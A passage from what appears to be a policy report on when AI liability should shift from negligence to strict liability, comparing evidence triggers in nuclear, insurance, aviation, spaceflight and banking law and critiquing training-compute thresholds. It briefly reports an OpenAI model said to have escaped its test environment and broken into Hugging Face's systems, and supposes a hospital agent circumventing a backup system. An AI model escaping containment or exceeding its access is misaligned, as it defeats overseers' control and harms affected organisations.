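| Date that decides the rule | Patient injured in year 2 | Patient injured in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | Negligence | Negligence |
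| Continued deployment after the trigger | Negligence | Strict liability, if the developer still supplied the agent |
| Harm | Negligence | Strict liability |
| Filing of the lawsuit | Strict liability | Strict liability |

Setting the liability rule by a model's **release** date gives developers the clearest notice, because they know the rule before they put the model on the market. It also gives them a reason to release models early and keep old ones in use. Suppose an agent earns $5 million a year and causes $8 million a year in expected harm despite reasonable care. A safer replacement would earn the same and cause $2 million a year in expected harm. If the developer releases the replacement after the trigger is met, it will be strictly liable for that harm and can expect to keep $3 million a year. It would earn $5 million by keeping the old agent, which still falls under negligence.

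**Continued deployment** reverses that choice. After the trigger, the old agent would lose the developer $3 million a year, while the replacement would still make $3 million. A notice period would give the developer time to switch, withdraw the agent or buy insurance. The rule works well for models that run on the developer's own servers but badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. If the developer stopped offering downloads in year 3, a patient injured by an existing copy in year 4 would have to prove negligence.

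Applying strict liability by the date of **harm** avoids this gap, since everyone injured after the trigger is met has the same claim. The developer of a downloadable model would then have to pay for accidents it could no longer prevent. If the legislature had published the trigger by year 1, the developer could have considered that risk then. A developer that saw a 50 percent chance of the trigger being met by a given date would expect to pay $4 million a year from that date for an agent that causes $8 million of harm a year, and might decide not to release the weights.

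If the **filing** date decides which rule applies, strict liability also covers accidents that happened before the trigger, which the developer can no longer prevent. The AI LEAD Act would take effect this way. It would cover any lawsuit filed after enactment, whenever the harm occurred, and give victims four years from discovering the harm to sue, according to its sponsors' summary (Durbin and Hawley, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). If a trigger law had the same terms, the patient injured in year 2 would do better to wait until year 3 to sue. If officials relied on lawsuits to learn about accidents, her delay would also hide evidence that the threshold was near.

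Insurers would find the filing rule hardest to price. Many liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. An insurer that priced a year 2 policy for negligence claims could therefore have to pay strict liability claims in year 5. Under the harm rule, an insurer that sells a one-year policy for year 4 already knows that the trigger has been met. Policies that instead cover claims made during the year would suit the filing rule better.

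The filing rule is also the most open to constitutional challenge. The Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment applies to criminal law, and in 1976 the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies compensate miners with lung disease who had already left the industry. But in 1998 it blocked a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had stopped mining coal. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas, 2015) considers whether temporary laws help or harm legal certainty. A trigger raises the same concern because developers know which rules may apply to them but not when the change will come.

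A legal challenge can make the date even less certain. If a developer contests the year 3 finding and loses in year 6, the patient injured in year 4 needs to know which rule applied to her. A statute that started strict liability only after the final ruling would give every developer an incentive to sue for the delay. Starting it from the original finding removes that incentive, and the developer can insure against losing the challenge.

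The hypothetical clause about three hospital incidents applied strict liability only to agents released more than 90 days after the health department confirmed the incidents. The agents that caused the incidents would therefore have stayed under negligence for as long as hospitals used them. If the clause instead covered any agent that a developer still supplied after the 90 days, it would also apply to those agents, and their developers would have three months to fix or withdraw them.

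## How have evidence triggers worked in other fields?

Scholars use the term adaptive regulation for rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for it. A government must commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to produce new facts to inform the review.

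The researchers searched for American examples, mostly in health, safety and environmental law, and found 32 initiatives. Only five met both conditions. Six of the rejected ones were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence, while others had gathered evidence without changing rules. The federal highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

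The most developed of the five programs sets limits on air pollution. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years, starting in 1980, and later paid for ten years of research on airborne particles so that new findings would be ready for the reviews. The agency began by limiting all suspended particles. As studies showed that small particles did the most harm, it switched to a limit on particles under 10 micrometers and then added one for those under 2.5. It often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after someone sued.

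In all five programs, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's advice about faulty cargo doors on DC-10s. McCray and colleagues also noticed that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed these arrangements on the agencies. The agencies had reasons to resist them, since re-examining old rules costs money and changing them can look like weakness.

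Later research is no more encouraging about planned reviews. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) write that every president since the 1970s has asked agencies to review old rules, but progress has been slow. They blame this partly on a mismatch between the reviews' goals and the institutions that carry them out.

A planned review still leaves the outcome open. Laws on nuclear power, terrorism insurance, air travel, spaceflight and banking go further by specifying a fact and the consequence that follows from it.

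### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear law contains the closest precedent for an AI liability trigger, because its trigger changes what victims have to prove. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, victims sued under ordinary state law, which might require them to prove negligence. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) added the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the federal nuclear regulator declares one, the plant's operator can no longer argue in its defense that it was careful or that the victim was careless. Victims also get more time to sue, but they must still prove their injury, its cause and the size of their loss.

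Congress did this without rewriting state tort law. It let the regulator put waivers into the insurance policies and government indemnity agreements that cover nuclear plants, and it gave victims the right to enforce those waivers in court. A legislature that required AI developers to carry insurance could do the same by making every policy include a promise not to contest fault once a trigger was met.

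The regulator adopted its criteria in 1968. The current version, in the eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, has two parts, and an accident must meet both.

- **Release.** Someone outside the plant received, or could have received, a radiation dose above a stated level, such as 20 rems to the whole body or 30 to the thyroid. (A rem is a unit of dose, and Americans receive about 0.3 a year from natural sources.) Contamination above a stated level across 100 square meters of land outside the plant also counts.
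- **Damage.** Within 30 days the accident killed or hospitalized at least five people outside the plant who showed clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material. Alternatively, it has caused or will probably cause $5 million of damage in total, $2.5 million to one person, or $5,000 to each of at least 50 people with a total of at least $1 million.

The regulator applied these criteria to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a reactor there overheated and was badly damaged. Radioactive gas escaped, and the governor advised some people living within five miles to leave.

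The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station, Unit 2* (1980) explains why the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The commission's staff made assumptions very generous to the residents. In one calculation, they assumed a person who always moved to wherever the radiation was highest, even though their totals would have required being in two places at once. Even so, most of the estimated doses were about a tenth of the thresholds, and the closest was about a quarter of its threshold. The largest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than half a percent of the whole-body threshold.

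Lawyers for residents replied that a child at the plant's boundary who stayed downwind for all 43 days of iodine releases could have reached the thyroid threshold. The commissioners rejected this scenario as unrealistic. Because radiation measurements are never exact, they were willing to treat the thresholds as a guide and would have counted a realistic estimate in the tens of rems.

The commissioners made no finding on damage. People had lost wages and business during the evacuation, and the lawsuits also claimed for mental suffering and lower property values. The commissioners could not put a figure on these losses before the lawsuits ended, and they doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation.

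The criteria rested on the assumption that an accident was extremely unlikely to do that much damage without also exceeding the release thresholds. Three Mile Island proved this wrong. By 2000, insurers and others had paid out more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, compared with a damage threshold of $5 million. The accident would probably have met the damage test if evacuation costs counted, but it came nowhere near the release thresholds.

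An AI law with two similar conditions could fail in the same way. Suppose it required both a certain number of confirmed injuries and $50 million of losses. An AI agent corrupts records at one hospital, and 300 other hospitals that use it shut it down and postpone operations while they check their own files. The losses pass $50 million within a week, but almost all of them come from these precautions. The legislature would need to say in advance whether such losses count. Excluding them would be hard to justify, because the shutdown is a reasonable response to a dangerous failure.

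The decision also took more than a year, although Congress had wanted it to be quick. The regulations give the commission 90 days from its public notice, after which failure to decide counts as a "no", but the commission can extend the deadline. It published the notice in July 1979. In March 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) extended the deadline to April 18, and the commissioners decided on April 16. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision, which prevented years of litigation over it but left residents with no appeal.

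A declaration might not have changed the outcome of the health claims. Ten test cases out of roughly 2,000 reached judgment in 1996, and the plaintiffs lost because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. They would have had to show this even with the waivers.

The commissioners acknowledged in 1980 that the criteria needed another look. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought the criteria reflected an outdated and too relaxed view of acceptable doses. In 1985 the commission proposed three alternatives. Two would have cut the whole-body threshold from 20 rems to 5 and replaced estimates of property damage with facts that officials could establish quickly, such as how many people had evacuated or lost their jobs. The other would have dropped the separate damage test.

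Utilities objected that 5 rems was too close to doses the rules already allowed. In *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew all three proposals and kept the 1968 criteria. It also rejected a petition that the advocacy group Public Citizen had filed in July 1979 for five residents. The group complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the answer had taken two decades. The commission said it had given the request to revise the criteria a low priority.

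Some of the reasons for keeping the criteria were sound. The statute requires both a substantial release and substantial damage, so the commission could not drop either test by itself. But it had also changed its mind and now expected that experts could estimate losses in time after a future accident. It did not settle whether evacuation costs count when little radiation escapes, the question Three Mile Island had raised.

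Inflation has meanwhile made the damage test easier to meet. The $5 million threshold of 1968 would be more than $45 million in today's money, so a much smaller accident can now qualify. The Price-Anderson liability cap avoids this problem because the law requires an inflation adjustment every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurance pool behind the cap at more than $16 billion, including $500 million of private insurance that plant owners must buy.

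The nuclear criteria do not take into account how close a reactor came to disaster, but Trout's AI proposal, which is modeled on nuclear law, would count near misses.

### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large attack. The act is relevant because its trigger depends on an official declaration, although it moves part of the cost to taxpayers and leaves liability rules largely unchanged.

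The Treasury secretary must certify that an event was an act of terrorism. The secretary originally needed the secretary of state and the attorney general to agree, and since 2015 has had to consult the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attack must have been intended to influence the public or the government and have caused more than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. Courts cannot review the secretary's decision.

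On April 15, 2013, two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror the next day. The Treasury Department never certified it as one, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Insurance Claims* (2023).

Insured losses may have been too small. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Massachusetts had recorded 207 property and casualty claims by January 2014 and that the total appeared to be below $5 million. But Treasury gave no explanation, and years later it was still unclear whether the obstacle had been the size of the losses or the requirement to establish the bombers' intent.

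Treasury's silence mattered even though the government was unlikely to pay anything. Many businesses had turned down terrorism cover, and their policies often excluded certified acts of terrorism. Insurers could use that exclusion to refuse claims only if Treasury certified the bombing, so they had to handle claims without knowing whether it applied. Most insurers interviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said similar silence after another attack could put them at risk of breaking state law or their own contracts.

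The law set no deadline for Treasury's decision. Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015) reports that an association of corporate risk managers asked for a deadline of 60 to 90 days and wanted Treasury to use insurers' loss estimates to speed up the decision. In 2020 GAO recommended that Treasury tell the public when it is considering whether to review an event, and Treasury agreed.

The nuclear rule works better when officials don't decide, because 90 days without a decision or an extension counts as a no. A similar deadline would have spared insurers the uncertainty that followed the Boston Marathon bombing.

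Congress meant the program to last three years. It renewed the law in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the 2019 renewal runs until the end of 2027. In the winter of 2014–15 the law lapsed for 12 days because the Senate had not voted in time. Congress also used the renewals to revise the terms. For example, until the 2007 renewal the law covered only attacks on behalf of foreign people or interests, so Treasury might have been unable to certify an attack by domestic extremists.

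GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) found that later renewals reduced the government's exposure by moving more of the cost to insurers. The government now pays only if an attack is certified and the industry's losses exceed a separate threshold, which rose from $100 million in 2015 to $200 million in 2020. A certified bombing with $150 million of losses would have qualified for help under the 2015 threshold but not the 2020 one.

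These renewals are the best argument in this history for sunset clauses. The expiry dates made Congress return to the program, and it could usually set stricter terms for the industry because insurers and property developers wanted a renewal badly enough to accept them. AI developers who wanted to keep a negligence rule past its expiry date might also accept stricter terms, perhaps including compulsory insurance.

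### Compensation for airline passengers

A trigger in international air travel law has changed a liability rule several times with little dispute. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable, up to a limit, for a passenger's death or bodily injury in an accident. Above the limit, it must pay unless it proves it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The convention covers passengers, so it does not affect the American rules on damage to people and property on the ground.

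The limit is now 151,880 special drawing rights, or roughly $200,000. The International Monetary Fund bases this unit of account on several major currencies. If an accident costs a passenger's family 400,000 special drawing rights, the airline owes the first 151,880 even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid paying the other 248,120 only by proving that it was not at fault.

Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reviews the limits on airline liability in the Montreal Convention. It checks how much consumer prices have risen in the countries whose currencies make up the Special Drawing Right, the unit in which the limits are set. If prices have risen more than 10 percent since the last revision, the agency notifies governments of new limits. These take effect six months later unless a majority of the convention's members object within the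 first three months.

| Effective date | Strict liability limit (special drawing rights) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003, when the convention took effect | 100,000 | |
| December 30, 2009 | 113,100 | 13.1% |
| December 28, 2019 | 128,821 | 13.9% |
| December 28, 2024 | 151,880 | 17.9% |

The 2014 review produced no increase because inflation had stayed below 10 percent. The agency measures inflation from the last revision, not the last review, so the 2019 increase covered ten years of rising prices. An AI trigger could likewise use a running total of incidents. If 29 serious incidents occurred in December and 29 more in January, a running total would reach a threshold of 30, but a count that restarted each calendar year would not.

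The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited an airline's liability to about $8,300 per passenger and had no mechanism for adjusting the limit. Governments doubled it in 1955, but a 1971 agreement to raise it to about $100,000 never took effect because too few countries ratified it. Governments learned from this, and under the Montreal Convention an increase takes effect unless a majority of them object. The EU's reviews of product liability, by contrast, led to changes only if legislators agreed to them.

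The five-year schedule is slow when prices rise quickly. Most of the inflation behind the 2024 increase occurred from 2021 to 2023, and passengers injured in those years were subject to the old limit. The convention allows an earlier revision only if inflation passes 30 percent and a third of the member countries ask for it.

The convention has also succeeded partly because each revision changes little. An increase that matches inflation restores the value of a limit that governments have already accepted. Moving AI developers from negligence to strict liability would impose a new cost on them, and they would fight it much harder than an inflation adjustment.

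### Commercial spaceflight

In 2004 Congress decided that companies selling trips to space needed time to experiment. It barred the FAA from making general safety rules to protect the people on board, although the agency could still protect people on the ground. Passengers would fly at their own risk after the company had warned them in writing.

Congress added an exception based on evidence. The FAA may restrict or ban a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board during a commercial flight. It may also act if the feature or practice contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury, even if no one was hurt.

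The exception became relevant on October 31, 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart during a test flight over California. The copilot died and the pilot was badly hurt. The tail was designed to rotate to slow the craft, but the copilot unlocked it too early and aerodynamic forces moved it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against a single human mistake of this kind.

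The FAA could have restricted the feature but issued no rule. Virgin Galactic added a device to its next craft that stops a pilot from unlocking the tail too soon, which may have made a rule seem unnecessary. The law provides only that the agency "may" act, so nobody could have forced it to. The death gave the FAA power to restrict only the feature that failed, not to write safety standards for other spacecraft.

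The ban on general rules was due to end in December 2012. Congress moved the date to October 2015, then to October 2023, and after several short extensions to January 1, 2028. If Congress had let the ban expire on any of these dates, the FAA would have gained full authority over passenger safety. The lenient period was planned to last eight years but will have lasted 23 by 2028.

These extensions show that a sunset gives the stricter rule only a limited advantage. Congress repeatedly put them into larger bills that it had to pass, such as those that keep the FAA running, and few legislators would reject such a bill over passenger safety in space. If a state set an expiry date for negligence in AI cases, its legislature could postpone the date in the annual budget. The state could require a separate vote on any extension, but a later legislature can usually repeal such a requirement.

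### Failing banks

The trigger in banking leaves supervisors much less choice. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to step in as a bank's capital falls.

Capital is the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. One of several ratios supervisors use compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and a bank needs at least 10 percent on this ratio to count as well capitalized. Below 8 percent, it is undercapitalized, must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth. Below 6 percent, supervisors must consider harsher measures, such as replacing managers. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent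 of total assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to close it or justify another course.

The consequences become more severe in steps, like the steps from negligence to uncapped strict liability. A bank can tell from the published ratios what will happen next, and it can avoid the harsher consequences by raising money early.

The system had its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2008. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that supervisors were using it about ten times as often as before, but that it had not prevented widespread losses to the federal deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

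The main reason was that falling capital is a late sign of trouble. A bank can make reckless loans for years while borrowers keep paying, and its capital drops only when it admits that they won't. Supervisors had often noticed the reckless lending well before then, but the capital-based rules did not yet require them to act. GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers tied to unsafe practices.

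Three large banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed in 2023 while they still counted as well capitalized. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, but accounting rules let it keep most of them on its books at roughly what it had paid. At the end of 2022 these unrecorded losses came to about $15 billion, against equity of about $16 billion. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The capital trigger had not required regulators to act before then.

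A simplified example shows how the ratio can mislead. A bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of debts, so its capital is 10 percent of its assets. If it had to sell its bonds today, it would receive $8 billion less than their value on its books. It would then have $2 billion of capital and $92 billion of assets, a ratio of about 2 percent. The trigger uses the 10 percent figure, although depositors who want their money back care about the 2 percent figure.

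Supervisors had warned Silicon Valley Bank about how it managed interest-rate and liquidity risks. After the bank failures of 2023, GAO again urged the use of triggers other than capital. A trigger can therefore be clear, mandatory and hard to evade, and still be activated too late because it measures the wrong thing. A count of injuries caused by AI could have the same weakness.

### What the records have in common

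| Field | Signal and threshold | Who decides | Consequence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Radiation release and offsite damage above stated levels | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without court review | Operator loses fault defenses | Not declared for Three Mile Island, and criteria unchanged since 1968 |
| Terrorism insurance | Intent to influence the public or government, and over $5 million of insured losses | Treasury secretary, without court review | Government can share losses above a further threshold | Boston bombing never certified, and law renewed four times |
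| Air travel | Inflation above 10 percent since the last revision | UN aviation agency, unless most member countries object | Higher limit for strict liability | Three increases in four reviews |
| Spaceflight | Serious injury or a high-risk event | FAA, which may decline to act | Limits on the feature responsible | No rule after the 2014 death, and end date moved repeatedly |
| Banking | Capital ratios below fixed levels | Supervisors, who must act | Growth limits, restoration plans and closure | Used often, but too late to prevent large losses |

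The two triggers that regularly changed anything rely on numbers that someone already calculates on a schedule. The other three depend on an official making a finding about a rare event, and none led to a stricter rule in the cases described here. Five cases are too few to prove that this difference explains the results. Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation and the Boston bombing caused modest insured losses, so officials may have been right not to make a declaration in either case.

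The better-supported lesson is that triggers work better when officials have less room to delay. The nuclear commission could extend its own deadline, Treasury had no deadline, and the FAA had no duty to decide. Bank supervisors and the aviation agency had much less room to wait. Still, the most successful trigger also has the least controversial consequence, and the only trigger that removes the question of fault did not take effect after the country's worst commercial reactor accident. There is little experience with the switch from fault-based to strict liability that an AI law would make.

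AI lacks some of the measurements that made these triggers possible. Radiation doses have agreed units, and several organizations measured them around Three Mile Island. Governments publish price indexes, and banks must file their accounts. There is no comparable measure of how much risk remains in an AI model after its developer has taken reasonable care, and the developer often controls the best evidence. Distance from the source is also a less useful test for AI. Nuclear law counts harm outside the plant's fence, but one flawed model may run in thousands of hospitals at once.

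Timing is also harder for AI. A five-year review suits consumer prices, and a year's delay may be tolerable for a reactor that is already shut down, but an AI developer might release several new models in that year. However, AI systems are so widely used that they will probably produce many more minor failures than reactors or spacecraft do. A legislature could use those failures to set a threshold that officials can test and revise before a catastrophe. The nuclear regulator has never had enough accidents to do this.

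## Can training compute show when liability should become stricter?

Training compute is the one technical measurement of AI models that legislators have already put into law. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, while California's law and the ARCH Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. Someone already calculates training compute, as with bank capital or consumer prices, so a legislature could immediately use it as a trigger for stricter liability if compute measured the right thing.

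### Counting the operations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it predicts text, which developers divide into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a standard language model, then:

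training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure from the research group Epoch AI. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38 percent of the American one.

A developer must choose both numbers before training, so it can know long before release whether its model will meet a compute threshold. The AI Act relies on this. According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the Act's threshold or learning that it will.

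Officials can also check the figure against the hardware, without testing the model. If a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁵ would have to explain how it used the remaining chip time.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to determine. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, and its own tests of this method show an average error of a factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. An injured patient could hardly estimate compute more accurately, so a compute trigger would need a duty on developers to report it.

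People can also disagree about which computation counts toward a threshold. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on later rounds. The model crosses the American threshold only if the later rounds count. They count in California, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) notes in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A liability statute would also have to settle whether to count later rounds, failed runs and experiments.

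### How far does a fixed line drift?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *T* operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes *T*/*r*³.

Nobody knows *r* well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho includes the later stages of training, which older estimates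 mostly miss. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and estimates a factor of 60.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Drift in three years | Compute that will then match a 10²⁶ model of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Older trend cited by Tadepalli | 2.7 | 20 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
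| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1,000 | 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 | 125,000 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| MIRI | 60 | 216,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

I would not lean on the bottom rows, since they require three more years of extraordinary gains.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains from algorithmic progress depend on training with a lot of compute, so a small developer may not get the full benefit.

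But even the older trend is fast enough to make a fixed threshold outdated. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models will fall below both the EU and American thresholds within three years. At Ho's best guess, training it will then take 10²³ operations. On the chips in the earlier example, that is about 70,000 chip-hours, or $140,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, compared with $140 million today. If a legislature chose 10²⁶ because it thought serious danger began there, the threshold would miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

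Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 125 in three years. Legislators who want to cover only the largest models would have to raise a 10²⁶ threshold to about 10²⁸ by the end of 2029, while those who want to cover a constant level of capability would have to lower it to about 10²³. The choice depends on which danger concerns them. A model that can help design a pathogen doesn't become safer because a newer model is bigger, which favors lowering the threshold. Raising it makes more sense if they are worried about new abilities that nobody has learned to defend against.

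Steady growth creates another problem for a trigger that changes the law for everyone once the first model passes a compute threshold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months. A clause that introduced strict liability when someone first trained a model with ten times the current record compute would therefore work much like a sunset clause with a slightly uncertain date. Legislators would learn only that a company had used more compute, as they already expected.

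### Capabilities that the count misses

After the main training run, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards success. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. A compute trigger would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 as less worrying than GPT-4.5. Such a trigger can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

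The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a finished model can also do better if it works on a problem for longer. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 2 × 10¹⁷ to write a million. The hospital's agent might be harmless with 1,000 tokens but able to get around the hospital's backup system with a million, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

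Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, lowers the count more directly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Ho. If today's models allowed the same reduction, the student of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 9 × 10²⁴ and would fall below both thresholds. A statute could add the teacher's compute to the student's. This is simple when one company owns both models, but a company that trains on a competitor's outputs may not know how much compute the competitor used.

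Specialized models can be dangerous with much less training compute. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ operations and found none. A compute trigger set at that level to catch tools for designing pathogens could therefore miss every model built for biology.

### How many models have crossed the lines?

Epoch's list contains 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. The entries stop in mid-2025, so the true numbers are now higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal estimate of about 10²⁷ operations for two leading models of 2026.

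The current total has to be estimated from projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. For the lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered only a few companies when legislators drafted it may soon cover much of the industry.

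Article 51 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes that necessary. The word "necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, much as the old review clauses did. In August 2025 the Commission was planning to brief national governments on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 it had not committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to act, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

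The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of users and the quality of the training data. Under the Commission's guidance, autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that power agents. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not, and officials can then correct the classification.

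Yet these duties apply to models on the market, so they may not cover a model that its developer is still testing. 虎嗅网 gives the example of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A liability trigger based on compute could avoid this gap by applying from the start of training.

### Choosing which models to examine

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly recommend them only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take this position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, calling training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". After that filter, they would use tests of what the model can do to determine which safety measures it needs. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler also argue for using compute as a filter.

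The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for such thresholds to work well. Her criticism also applies when a threshold is used only to select models for testing, since officials may never test a dangerous model that falls below it. Giving officials the power to designate smaller models partly solves this problem, provided someone notices those models.

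However, a compute threshold that wrongly catches safe models does much less harm if it triggers an examination than if it triggers strict liability. Suppose 30 models cross the threshold and only three are dangerous. An examination would make 27 developers pay for tests they didn't need. Strict liability would make them pay for every accident their models cause, and some might withhold useful products. A legislature can therefore set a low threshold for examinations and accept many false alarms, which it could not sensibly do for liability.

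Setting the threshold by company instead of by model would avoid some of the measurement problems. California already combines compute with a revenue test. A test based on a company's total spending would include reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs, and no one would have to assign them to a particular model. Outsiders can begin to measure this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Company size is also a better guide than compute to whether a developer could pay damages.

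But a company test would put a large developer's harmless spam filter under the stricter rule and exempt a start-up whose distilled model can be used to attack hospitals. The start-up is also more likely to be unable to pay damages. A spending threshold would also have to keep rising. Epoch finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, so a threshold set to cover only the most expensive training run would have to be 43 times higher three years later to do the same.

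Neither kind of threshold measures how much risk remains after reasonable care. A compute threshold could still be used earlier in the process, to determine which developers must register their models, submit them to independent tests and report incidents. Officials could also have the power to impose these duties on developers of smaller models. If a developer refused the tests, the law could presume that strict liability applied to its model until the developer proved otherwise. The patient in the hospital case would then benefit from the threshold without having to prove how much compute was used to train the agent that deleted her records.

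## Can test results show when liability should become stricter?

Training compute can help officials choose which models to test. If the tests are good enough, a legislature could also let the results change the liability rule. Some AI developers already tie decisions to test results in their safety policies. They name an ability that would be too dangerous without strong safeguards (a capability threshold) and explain how reaching it would affect whether they develop or release a model.

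### From a threat to a threshold

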